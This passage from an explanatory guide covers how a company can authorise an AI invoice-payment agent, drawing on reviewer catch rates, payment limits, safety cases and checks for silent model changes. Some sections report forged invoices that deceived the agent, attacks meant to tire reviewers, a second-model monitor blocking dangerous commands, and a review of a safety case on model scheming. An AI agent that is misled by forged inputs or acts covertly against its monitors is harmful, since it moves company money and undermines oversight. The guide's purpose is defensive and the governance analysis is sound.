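A delay gives staff time to cancel a payment before the money leaves. The bank could hold each of the agent's payments for one working day and send an employee a list of them. This does little harm for invoices, which are often not due for weeks. The list has to come from the bank, because an agent that has misread an invoice will also describe the payment wrongly. Someone also has to read the list, because the delay alone won't stop a wrong payment.

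The company can rely on reversing changes to records only after it has tried doing so. An employee could alter ten supplier records in a copy of the accounting system, ask a colleague to restore them from the previous day's backup, and time how long it takes. This may show that restoring the backup also erases every legitimate change made since the backup. For payments, the company should ask its bank how quickly the company must report a mistake and how often recalls succeed.

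### Human approval also needs evidence

Most companies would prefer that an employee approve each payment. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, 40 bad proposals reach the reviewer every month. A reviewer who catches 70% of them misses 12, worth about $36,000, while one who catches 30% misses 28, worth about $84,000. The written procedure is the same for both, so the company can't tell from it which reviewer it has. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other.

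Recent experiments suggest that 30% is not too pessimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 such faults (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into fixing it.

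Seeing the agent fail seemed to help participants only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it may overstate the effect.

Yan studied 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding it, they let through 32%.

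Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable. The session also took only about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose real money. Even so, a company that answers every difficult question about authority with "ask an employee" may also be putting off the decision, and its employees may then approve excessive actions.

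The largest test comes from a vendor, Anthropic. For its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the company's coding agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a second AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone.

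Anthropic published these results to justify turning the automatic check on by default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Employees guarding their own company's money may be more careful. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. A plan gives people more to disagree with, though they may also read more carefully when the agent asks less often and about something larger.

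Habits also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of the same agent turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Usage figures alone can't show whether experienced users have learned that the agent deserves this trust or are just tired of approving each action.

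None of these studies involved invoices. Comparing an amount with an order is easier than finding a hidden fault in a program, so the invoice company's staff could do much better. The company has to measure its own reviewers to find out.

### Measuring and improving the review

Hsu and colleagues propose four main measures, three of which come from ordinary approval logs.

| Measure | What should worry the company | Why it is not conclusive |
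|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Most approvals take two seconds | A simple invoice may need only a glance |
| Edits | Nobody ever corrects a proposal | Staff may reject bad proposals without correcting them |
| Rejections | None in a month when the agent's test results suggest about 27 errors | The agent may have improved since the test |
| Planted errors | Staff miss most of them | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

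Planting errors is the only direct way to test whether staff catch them. The company could add 20 false proposals to a month's queue, including wrong amounts, duplicates and unfamiliar account numbers, and set its software to block any that staff approve. If staff catch 14, the observed rate is 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 49%, which would let through 20 wrong payments a month rather than 12. The company should also report results for mistakes and forgeries separately.

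Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Hsu and colleagues call for protections against using the results to punish people, and acknowledge that nobody has yet established what approval time or catch rate shows adequate review. The results may also overstate how carefully staff usually review if the company reveals each planted error immediately, since the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that people look harder just after seeing a failure.

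If a reviewer misses too many errors, the company can change the task before blaming the reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. If approving an invoice takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the company should shorten the form.

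*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further measures, including having reviewers give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, keeping workloads low enough to leave time to think, and auditing a sample of approvals. It also recommends that reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. For invoices, an employee could type in the amount and account number from the original document before the agent's figures appear. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI, but that people prefer systems that don't require it. Checking invoices this way also uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the company might do this only for the largest payments.

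Reviewing fewer invoices would help too. In the 33 hours a month it would take to spend 30 seconds on each of 4,000 invoices, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 400. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. The company should set the rules for choosing those actions rather than let the agent choose, because an agent fooled by a forged invoice may not be uncertain about it. The Consensus also warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers out. A fraudster could send dozens of slightly odd invoices so that reviewers are no longer reading closely when the fraudulent one arrives.

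Approving an agent's work can also erode the skills needed to check it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues. An employee who has only clicked "approve" for a year may no longer remember which supplier always bills in euros. Processing some invoices by hand every week would preserve that knowledge, which the company would also need if it had to switch the agent off.

### When an automatic stop is safer than a reviewer

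Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that acts alone within hard limits potentially safer than one with an unreliable human fallback. Such an agent needs a safe state that it enters automatically when something goes wrong. For the invoice agent, this could mean that payments stay in the queue, supplier records stay unchanged, and the owner receives an alert. The triggers might be an account number that is not on the list, an empty list of orders, or a total above the daily limit.

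Their argument is convincing for small invoices. A payment limit works as well on the four-thousandth invoice as on the first, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. The company also can't test in advance how attentive a reviewer will be, but it can test the stop completely by setting off each trigger and checking that no money moves.

The argument depends on two assumptions that do not always hold. The first is that stopping is harmless. An invoice can wait a day, but an agent that runs a hospital's medicine orders or a power supply might do more damage by stopping than by continuing. The second is that somebody foresaw the problem. An employee might wonder why a cleaning company is billing for steel, but if no rule mentions steel, no trigger would catch it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even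 though its figures favour the automatic check.

Most companies will need both. The invoice company could rely on hard limits and a tested stop for small routine payments, and reserve its reviewers for large or unusual ones.

### Widening authority in steps

The cyber agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate favour widening an agent's access gradually and recommend reducing it after failures. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to decide in advance what evidence each increase in access requires. For the invoice agent, the steps could look like this.

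| Step | What the agent may do | Largest direct loss | What the company needs before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and list proposals in a separate file | None from payments by the agent | Answers about the accounting connector, and a clean result on a fresh sample |
| 2 | Add proposals to the payment queue for approval | Depends on the reviewers | A measured catch rate, logs that link payments to emails, and safe storage for bank credentials |
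| 3 | Pay known suppliers' invoices under $500, up to $20,000 a day | $60,000 | Several months of daily checks, including planted errors that staff found in time |
| 4 | The same, up to $40,000 a day | $120,000 | A new decision for each further increase |

Raising one limit at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem. The company should also decide beforehand what would return the agent to its previous limit, such as a single attempt to pay an account not on the list, because after a year without trouble people will be tempted to explain such an attempt away.

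A good record at one payment limit is weak evidence about fraud at a higher one. Criminals have little reason to study an agent that can pay only $499 at a time. If the company raises the limit to $50,000, the same agent becomes a much more attractive target. Before a large increase, the company needs to run new tests with hostile emails.

### When to refuse

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that if a system's security "cannot tolerate the remaining risk" after remedies are applied, it may not be a good use for a language model.

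A company should refuse to let an agent take an action if a single failure could cause harm that the company could neither withstand nor reverse, and no limit outside the vendor's product would prevent it. It should also refuse if the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk and whom money could not compensate, such as patients. A promise of human approval should not change the decision unless the company has measured how well its reviewers work. If an adequate control would leave the agent with nothing useful to do, the company may as well keep the old process.

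Changing suppliers' bank details is such a case for the invoice company. One forged notice could misdirect about $60,000, and the agent accepted some forged notices in its test. The only adequate control is for an employee to phone the supplier on a number already on file. After the call, the employee can enter the new account number in a minute, so letting the agent do it would save almost no time. The company should refuse the agent this permission and have it forward each notice to the employee who makes the call.

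## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The invoice company has refused to let the agent change suppliers' bank details. It still has to decide whether the agent may read invoices, propose payments and release small ones, and no law or standard specifies how much evidence each permission needs. Regulators and researchers have suggested several answers, but they disagree about whether good evidence can ever justify risky uses and who should produce that evidence.

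### Low-risk tasks only

The most cautious answer comes from the six cyber agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, partly because there is hardly any good evidence yet about riskier uses. Small changes in wording can change the results of security tests for agents, and the tests capture only some of the conditions that agents meet in real use. The agencies think this makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

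They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If a cleaning company charges the same $400 every month, a standing order at the bank would pay the bill without a person or an agent reading the invoice.

A rule this simple is hard to argue around, which helps when a manager has already promised savings. But it leaves out how far controls can lower a task's risk. Releasing payments is dangerous when the agent has an unlimited bank login, but much less so if the bank limits it to $20,000 a day. The word "non-sensitive" may also exclude more than the agencies intend. A strict reader could forbid the agent even to open a finance mailbox, because it contains sensitive information. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, and a company that pays invoices can reasonably accept somewhat more risk than a power station.

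### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with SR 26-2, which ties the rigour of validation to a model's "materiality". Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output (exposure) and what the bank uses that output for (purpose). For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to keep it on a list, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model needs much closer scrutiny, including "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed.

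These principles also apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. They would suit the invoice agent well because its exposure grows from almost nothing when it only reads invoices to $12 million a month if it can pay all of them, even though the model stays the same. The company could also test whether its own challenge is effective by asking when a critic last delayed a project.

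However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents, so banks still need an answer, though the exclusion lets them choose it. The invoice company is in much the same position, except that no examiner will check its answer.

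### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence by who produced it. At Level 1, "asserted", the organisation compiles a description of its agent from its own documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, "validated", it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, "verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests in that environment and signs the report.

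Each of the four parts of a claim about an agent gets its own level: its autonomy (T), its domain of use (O), its permitted and prohibited actions (A), and its controls (C). The lowest one sets the overall level:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

The invoice company has tested the agent on its own invoices and tried forbidden actions in a copy of the accounting system, so the domain and the actions are at Level 2. Autonomy and controls are at Level 1, because the company has never measured whether employees check the agent's proposals and has only planned the limits at the bank. The whole claim is also at Level 1, rather than the average of 1.5, because the untested parts are the ones that protect the money.

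The levels describe who did the checking, not how difficult the tests were. An independent assessor who sent the agent five clumsy forgeries could produce Level 3 evidence that is weaker than the evidence from the company's own 60. Required minimum results help, but the organisation can set them too low. Hsu and colleagues suggest the cheaper levels for lower-risk agents and Level 3 for higher-risk ones, but they don't settle exactly how the level should depend on the risk or who would qualify as an independent assessor.

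### Arguing the case

Safety engineers often ask for a written argument, called a safety case, that links the evidence to the decision. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the system best, has to show how the system meets it. This approach suits a fast-changing industry, where a detailed list of required measures may be out of date before anyone finishes it.

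*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers add "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. A safety case for letting the invoice agent release small payments could start like this.

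| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's automatic payments cannot cost the company more than $60,000 before staff stop them |
| Evidence | The bank refused a test payment of $501 and another that would have taken the day's total above $20,000; staff found every planted error and stopped payments within three working days |
| Reasoning | At most $20,000 can leave the account each day, and $20,000 × 3 = $60,000 |
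| Defeaters | The agent can also pay with a company card; all the planted errors were wrong amounts, so nobody knows whether staff would notice a false account number |

The company card makes the reasoning invalid, because the bank's limit would no longer cover every payment. The company can fix this by cancelling the card. The planted errors are a weakness in the evidence, and the company can strengthen it by planting some false account numbers. If a doubt remains, someone with the authority to accept it should do so in writing.

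A checklist would probably ask whether the agent has a daily limit and whether staff check its payments. The company could truthfully answer yes to both while a false account number went unnoticed for months. Writing out the reasoning makes it easier to see that the check must be able to catch that error.

### Good writing and weak evidence

A persuasive document can also make a dangerous system look safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found the safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in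 which authors assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, wrote at great length and left out the people who operated it. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

A recent AI example is much better written but has some of the same weaknesses. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the safety case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, but note that it never defines "severe harm" and lists several defeaters without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

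The reviewers also disputed a central step in the reasoning, the claim that a model could cause severe harm only if it could act as covertly as the most skilled humans. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This harm required no concealment, so good test results on covert behaviour are little evidence that a model can't cause harm in the same way. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release or wrote it only as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a release. One reviewer, Bloomfield, helped invent the review method, so he has some interest in its success.

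Reviewers without four person-months to spare may never get that far. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), they sometimes have to search through so much material for the argument and evidence that they mainly review the presentation. AI makes this worse because it can write a coherent case that nobody in the organisation understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. At the invoice company, a colleague could ask the manager who approves small payments what happens to the $60,000 figure if staff miss a day's check. A manager who understands the case would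 answer that it rises to $80,000.

Another remedy is to search for defeaters systematically. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, recommends recording them as part of the case and writing a "counter-case", which argues that the main claim is false. For the invoice agent, an employee could spend a morning writing "How I would steal $100,000 through this system". Some practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the final document would invite unfair criticism. That risk seems worth taking, because later readers need the record to tell when an old doubt applies again.

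Even a good safety case depends on what the vendor and the laboratory disclose. Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models that they could build on in their own. Habli and colleagues, who favour the approach, concede that there is little firm evidence that requiring safety cases makes systems safer. For the invoice company, a safety case is useful mostly for finding gaps before they cost money, and a page for each permission should be enough.

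### The authorisation record

Once the company has weighed the evidence, it must record its decision in a form others can check. The World Economic Forum offers a template called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so an organisation that uses the same product for two jobs needs two profiles. The template has seven sections. The last column shows what the invoice company might enter for proposing payments.

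| Section | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose and limits | Propose payments for typed invoices from existing suppliers; pass handwritten bills and invoices with decimal commas to an employee |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | One invoice mailbox, the list of orders and the payment queue |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with the checks each needs | May add proposals; may not edit supplier records, release money or write to suppliers |
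| D. Controls and enforcement | How systems enforce those limits | A login that cannot edit supplier records; no bank credentials |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and what the agent must achieve before it gets more authority | Two errors in 300 invoices; three of 60 forgeries accepted; no automatic payments until the company has measured its reviewers |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in use, and every change | Versions in use on the first day; results of planted errors |
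| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved it, and when they will review it | The finance manager as owner; a director who accepts the risk |

Approval has three stages. In the design stage, the organisation completes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests. The agent's owner and the person accountable for the risk must both approve this draft before the second stage begins. In the second stage, engineers build the controls and test the agent where it can do no lasting harm. The agent may go live only if the controls work in the real system, the test results meet the thresholds set earlier, monitoring is running, and the people responsible have signed. In the third stage, the organisation monitors the agent and approves any change to its authority.

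The two signatures are useful only if they come from different people. If the finance manager's bonus depends on the savings, somebody else should accept the risk. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to decide in advance who settles a disagreement between the two signers.

The template has no section for the reasoning, and it leaves the thresholds to the organisation. A company could complete all seven sections and still be unable to explain why two errors in 300 are acceptable. The invoice company should attach its one-page argument, along with any defeaters it has accepted and any objections from staff. A low-risk trial needs only a short record, since the World Economic Forum expects more detail as risk increases.

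### The invoice agent at four levels of authority

Suppose the vendor has confirmed which subcontractors see the invoices and when they delete them, and the company has checked that revoking the mailbox login works. The company still doesn't know who writes the accounting connector. It could then decide as follows.

| Authority | Evidence required | What is missing | Controls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
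| Read invoices and draft notes for staff | A test on the company's own invoices; proof that the login can only read one mailbox; a list of everyone who receives the data | Nothing that should prevent it | Read-only login; no outgoing messages; employees check figures before using them | Approve now |
| Propose payments for approval | A passing result on a fresh sample; a known developer and a fixed version for the connector; a login that cannot edit supplier records | The fresh sample, and all the answers about the connector and its login | Employee approval on a screen that shows the account number; planted errors; no bank credentials | Approve once the answers arrive; until then, the agent lists proposals in a separate file |
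| Release payments under $500 | A measured catch rate for reviewers; successful tests of the bank's limits; safe storage for credentials; logs that link each payment to an email | All of it | $20,000 a day; account numbers that staff have confirmed by phone; a one-day delay; daily checks | Not yet; decide again after several months of proposals |
| Change bank details and release any payment | Proof that skilled fraudsters could not deceive the agent, and an extremely low error rate | The proof does not exist, and the agent accepted three of 60 forgeries | None that would leave the agent with useful work | Refuse |

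The company approves reading even though the agent made mistakes in its test, because an employee can catch a wrong figure by comparing it with the invoice before anyone acts on it. The evidence still missing for proposals is easy to get. Checking the fresh sample takes about 25 hours, and the vendor should be able to find out who writes its connector. If the vendor can't do so within a few weeks, the company has a reason to look for another one.

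Small payments have to wait because the evidence for them can only come from the previous level. The company cannot know how many errors its reviewers catch until they have reviewed real proposals for some time. In the meantime, it can test the bank's limits with a small sum in a separate account.

The last level combines a permission the company has already refused with the power to pay any invoice. More testing would not help much, because even if the agent resisted the next 1,000 forgeries, calling the supplier would still be safer.

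That suggests the company has enough evidence for any of these decisions when no further check it could realistically run is likely to change the decision. A fresh sample could easily change the decision on proposals, so it is worth spending 25 hours on one. Testing another 1,000 forgeries would not change the refusal on bank details.

### Which thresholds are judgements

Some of the inputs are facts that other companies with the same results would have to acknowledge. The agent accepted three forgeries, its login either can or cannot edit supplier records, and $20,000 a day for three days is $60,000.

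The evidence does not determine where to set the thresholds. Allowing three errors in 300 rather than four, and requiring 95% confidence rather than 99%, are matters of judgement. So are the $500 limit, the "several months" of proposals, the three days allowed for finding an error, and the decision that the company could survive a $60,000 loss. The company should not count on recovering that sum from others. According to the article in American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. If the agent costs $2,000 a month, such a cap would leave the company to bear at least $36,000 of the loss.

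A more cautious organisation, such as a charity with small reserves, might decide that it can lose no more than $15,000. With the same three days, its daily limit would be $5,000. At an average of $250 per small invoice, the agent could pay about 20 a day, or 420 a month, which would save 35 hours of checking instead of 110. The charity might reasonably decide that this is too little to justify giving the agent bank credentials, and let it only propose payments. An organisation that followed the cyber agencies' guidance strictly would probably only let it read.

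A company willing to take more risk might allow small payments after one month instead of several, or accept a possible loss of $200,000. Raising only the daily limit would gain it little, because its 1,300 small invoices come to about $325,000 a month, or $15,500 a working day, and already fit under the $20,000 daily limit on most days. It would also have to raise the $500 limit on each payment, after new tests with hostile emails. Neither company should let the agent change bank details.

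### The cost of refusing a useful system

A fair comparison includes the existing process's errors, even though refusing the agent feels safe because nobody gets blamed for a payment it never made. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Suppose the company's employees, entering invoices by hand, also get two in 300 wrong, or about 27 a month. If the agent makes as many errors and reviewers catch 70% of them, about eight remain, so rejecting the agent because of those eight would leave the company with 27.

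Comparing the agent with the old process has limits, because nobody may have checked whether the old process was good enough, and the agent may make different kinds of errors. A fraudster could exploit the agent repeatedly, whereas employees' typing errors rarely all benefit the same person. The company should therefore compare the agent with the old process on ordinary mistakes and judge fraud separately.

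For small payments, the company can estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $40, the daily checks take an hour, the agent gets 1% of small invoices wrong, and the company recovers half of the money paid in error.

| Effect of automatic small payments | Per month |
|---|---|
| 110 hours of checking saved | +$4,400 |
| 21 hours of daily checks added | −$840 |
| Half of $3,300 in wrong payments lost | −$1,650 |
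| Net benefit | about $1,900 |

Waiting a year would therefore cost about $23,000. A single worst-case loss of $60,000 would cancel more than two and a half years of the benefit, so the company should go ahead only if it expects such losses to be much less frequent than one every two and a half years. Checking 12,000 invoices would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000, or nearly two years' benefit, which is too much to spend on supporting a permission that the bank's limits already make tolerable.

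Refusing can do much more harm elsewhere. If a hospital rejects a model that would have caught some cases of sepsis early, patients may die without anyone connecting their deaths to the decision. Hsu and colleagues argue that banks are adopting agents more slowly than the agents' abilities warrant, because outsiders cannot easily assess those abilities. They also worry that a serious accident could provoke crude regulation that blocks useful agents too. Some of them work for MLCommons, which sponsors their scheme, so they have an interest in wider assessment. But their concern applies to any organisation that demands proof no test can give.

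A flat refusal can also lead employees to use AI without the company's knowledge. An employee who is behind with 190 invoices a day may paste them into a personal AI account, where the company has no contract, logs or limits. Approving the agent for read-only access gives that employee a safer alternative and lets the company collect the evidence it needs for the next decision.

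## Keeping the approval valid as the system changes

Suppose by spring the vendor has named the accounting connector's developer, the agent has passed a test on a new sample of invoices, and the company lets the agent add proposals to the payment queue. That approval is based on tests of one combination of model, product, settings and connectors. Other companies control most of those parts and can change them without asking.

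| Part | Who can change it | What the company might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The laboratory or the vendor | Different answers to the same invoice |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor | More or fewer questions to employees |
| Safety filters | The laboratory or the vendor | Refusals to read a chemical supplier's invoices |
| Servers and their software | The laboratory or a cloud provider | Occasional odd mistakes |
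| Connectors | Their developers | Missing or rearranged fields |
| Subcontractors | The vendor | Possibly nothing |

### Faults behind an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers although Anthropic had not replaced them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in how the company ran the models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer documents. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In late August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the same week, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's choices.

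The share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a customer could receive many poor answers while most saw none. A buyer should therefore record both the model's name and the company that hosts it.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation until late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. That was 38 days after the misdirected requests began, long enough for the invoice company to process about 5,000 invoices.

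In spring 2026 Anthropic degraded its coding agent, Claude Code, by changing the product around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make the agent faster, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made the agent forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that instruction, but when Anthropic ran a broader set, scores on one test fell by 3%, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

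These changes affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and so potentially the products that vendors had built with it, but not vendors that sent requests straight to the model. A customer who knew only that its vendor "uses Claude" could not have told whether it was affected.

Hidden instructions can also change without the developer's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the social network X ran its chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

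### Different models under the same name

Some sellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited three. They requested eight models from each, sent a standard set of questions, and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one requested. At two of the three resellers, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

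The researchers also tested their method on services they set up themselves. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, false alarms would account for less than one of the 11 mismatches on average. The matches are still probabilistic evidence, and they don't show what the resellers intended. The study also excluded official cloud services, so its 46% figure doesn't apply to them. But a small vendor under pressure to cut costs could buy from a reseller like those in the study, and the invoice company can ask which firm bills its vendor for the model.

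A substituted model can be hard to spot in ordinary tests. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the genuine models, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini scored 42.9% and 44.6% on a set of science questions, but 3.3% and 14.4% on competition mathematics. A buyer whose test set contains only clean, typed invoices could miss a similar switch.

Confirming the model's identity is not enough either. In identity checks, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

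Legitimate hosts differ too, especially for open models, which any company can run on its own servers. A host may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or adjust the model for its own purposes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared Meta's original Llama models with 31 commercial services running them, and found that 11 services produced a different distribution of answers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running the same open model from OpenAI, and found differences of up to 4.8 points in overall quality scores and up to 9.5 points on a mathematics test.

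*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compared a Llama model at two hosts on sorting 1,000 support tickets, a task fairly close to handling invoices. When the model received a few worked examples, it scored 0.255 at the first host and 0.409 at the second, partly because the first returned far more answers that the software could not read. Without examples, the first host did better, scoring 0.378 against 0.319. The hosts also stored the model at different precision, so the study cannot separate the effect of the host from that of the precision. It does show that a vendor's move to a "better" host could make its own product worse.

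Price is a poor guide to how hosts of the same model differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged close to the official price for popular open models, while their speed and the length of text they accepted varied much more.

### Detecting a change

The invoice company can run a fixed set of old invoices through the agent every week and look for new errors. This measures what the company cares about, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a host misdirects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic did at first, and one misdirected request in ten leads to a wrong invoice. A run of 300 invoices would have only a 21% chance of revealing such an error (1 − 0.9992³⁰⁰). If the share of misdirected requests rose to 16%, the chance would exceed 99%, but only for a test run while the fault was at that level. The company should spread the cases over the week and mix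 them with real invoices, which also makes it harder for a supplier to recognise them and handle them differently.

Comparing the spread of a model's answers over time is more sensitive. If a model asked the same question 100 times starts its reply with "Yes" 60 times in March and 30 times in April, something has probably changed, even if both replies are acceptable. A test by Gao and colleagues that makes this kind of comparison typically detected 77% across a range of deliberate alterations, using about ten answers per question.

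Chauvin and colleagues monitored services using the probabilities that some of them report for each possible next word. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or about 0.9 per service per year, and none on the 19 from OpenAI. Two providers said they could not share details and two others did not reply, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the changes mattered. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin's team could reach on one large marketplace reported the probabilities. Where the method does work, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at the prices they assumed, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

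The same group later found a way to do without them, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They searched for prompts to which two different first words are almost equally probable. A tiny change in the model then makes one of the words stop appearing. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, showing that on 29 January the host had started sending requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. A customer who never read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received the new model.

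Such methods show that something changed, but not whether the agent will handle invoices worse. They can also mistake an honest host's settings for a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a host's hidden instructions can cause this error in text-based tests, and instead compares which tools the model chooses. For the invoice agent, a similar check would compare how often it proposes a payment, asks an employee or stops when given the same cases.

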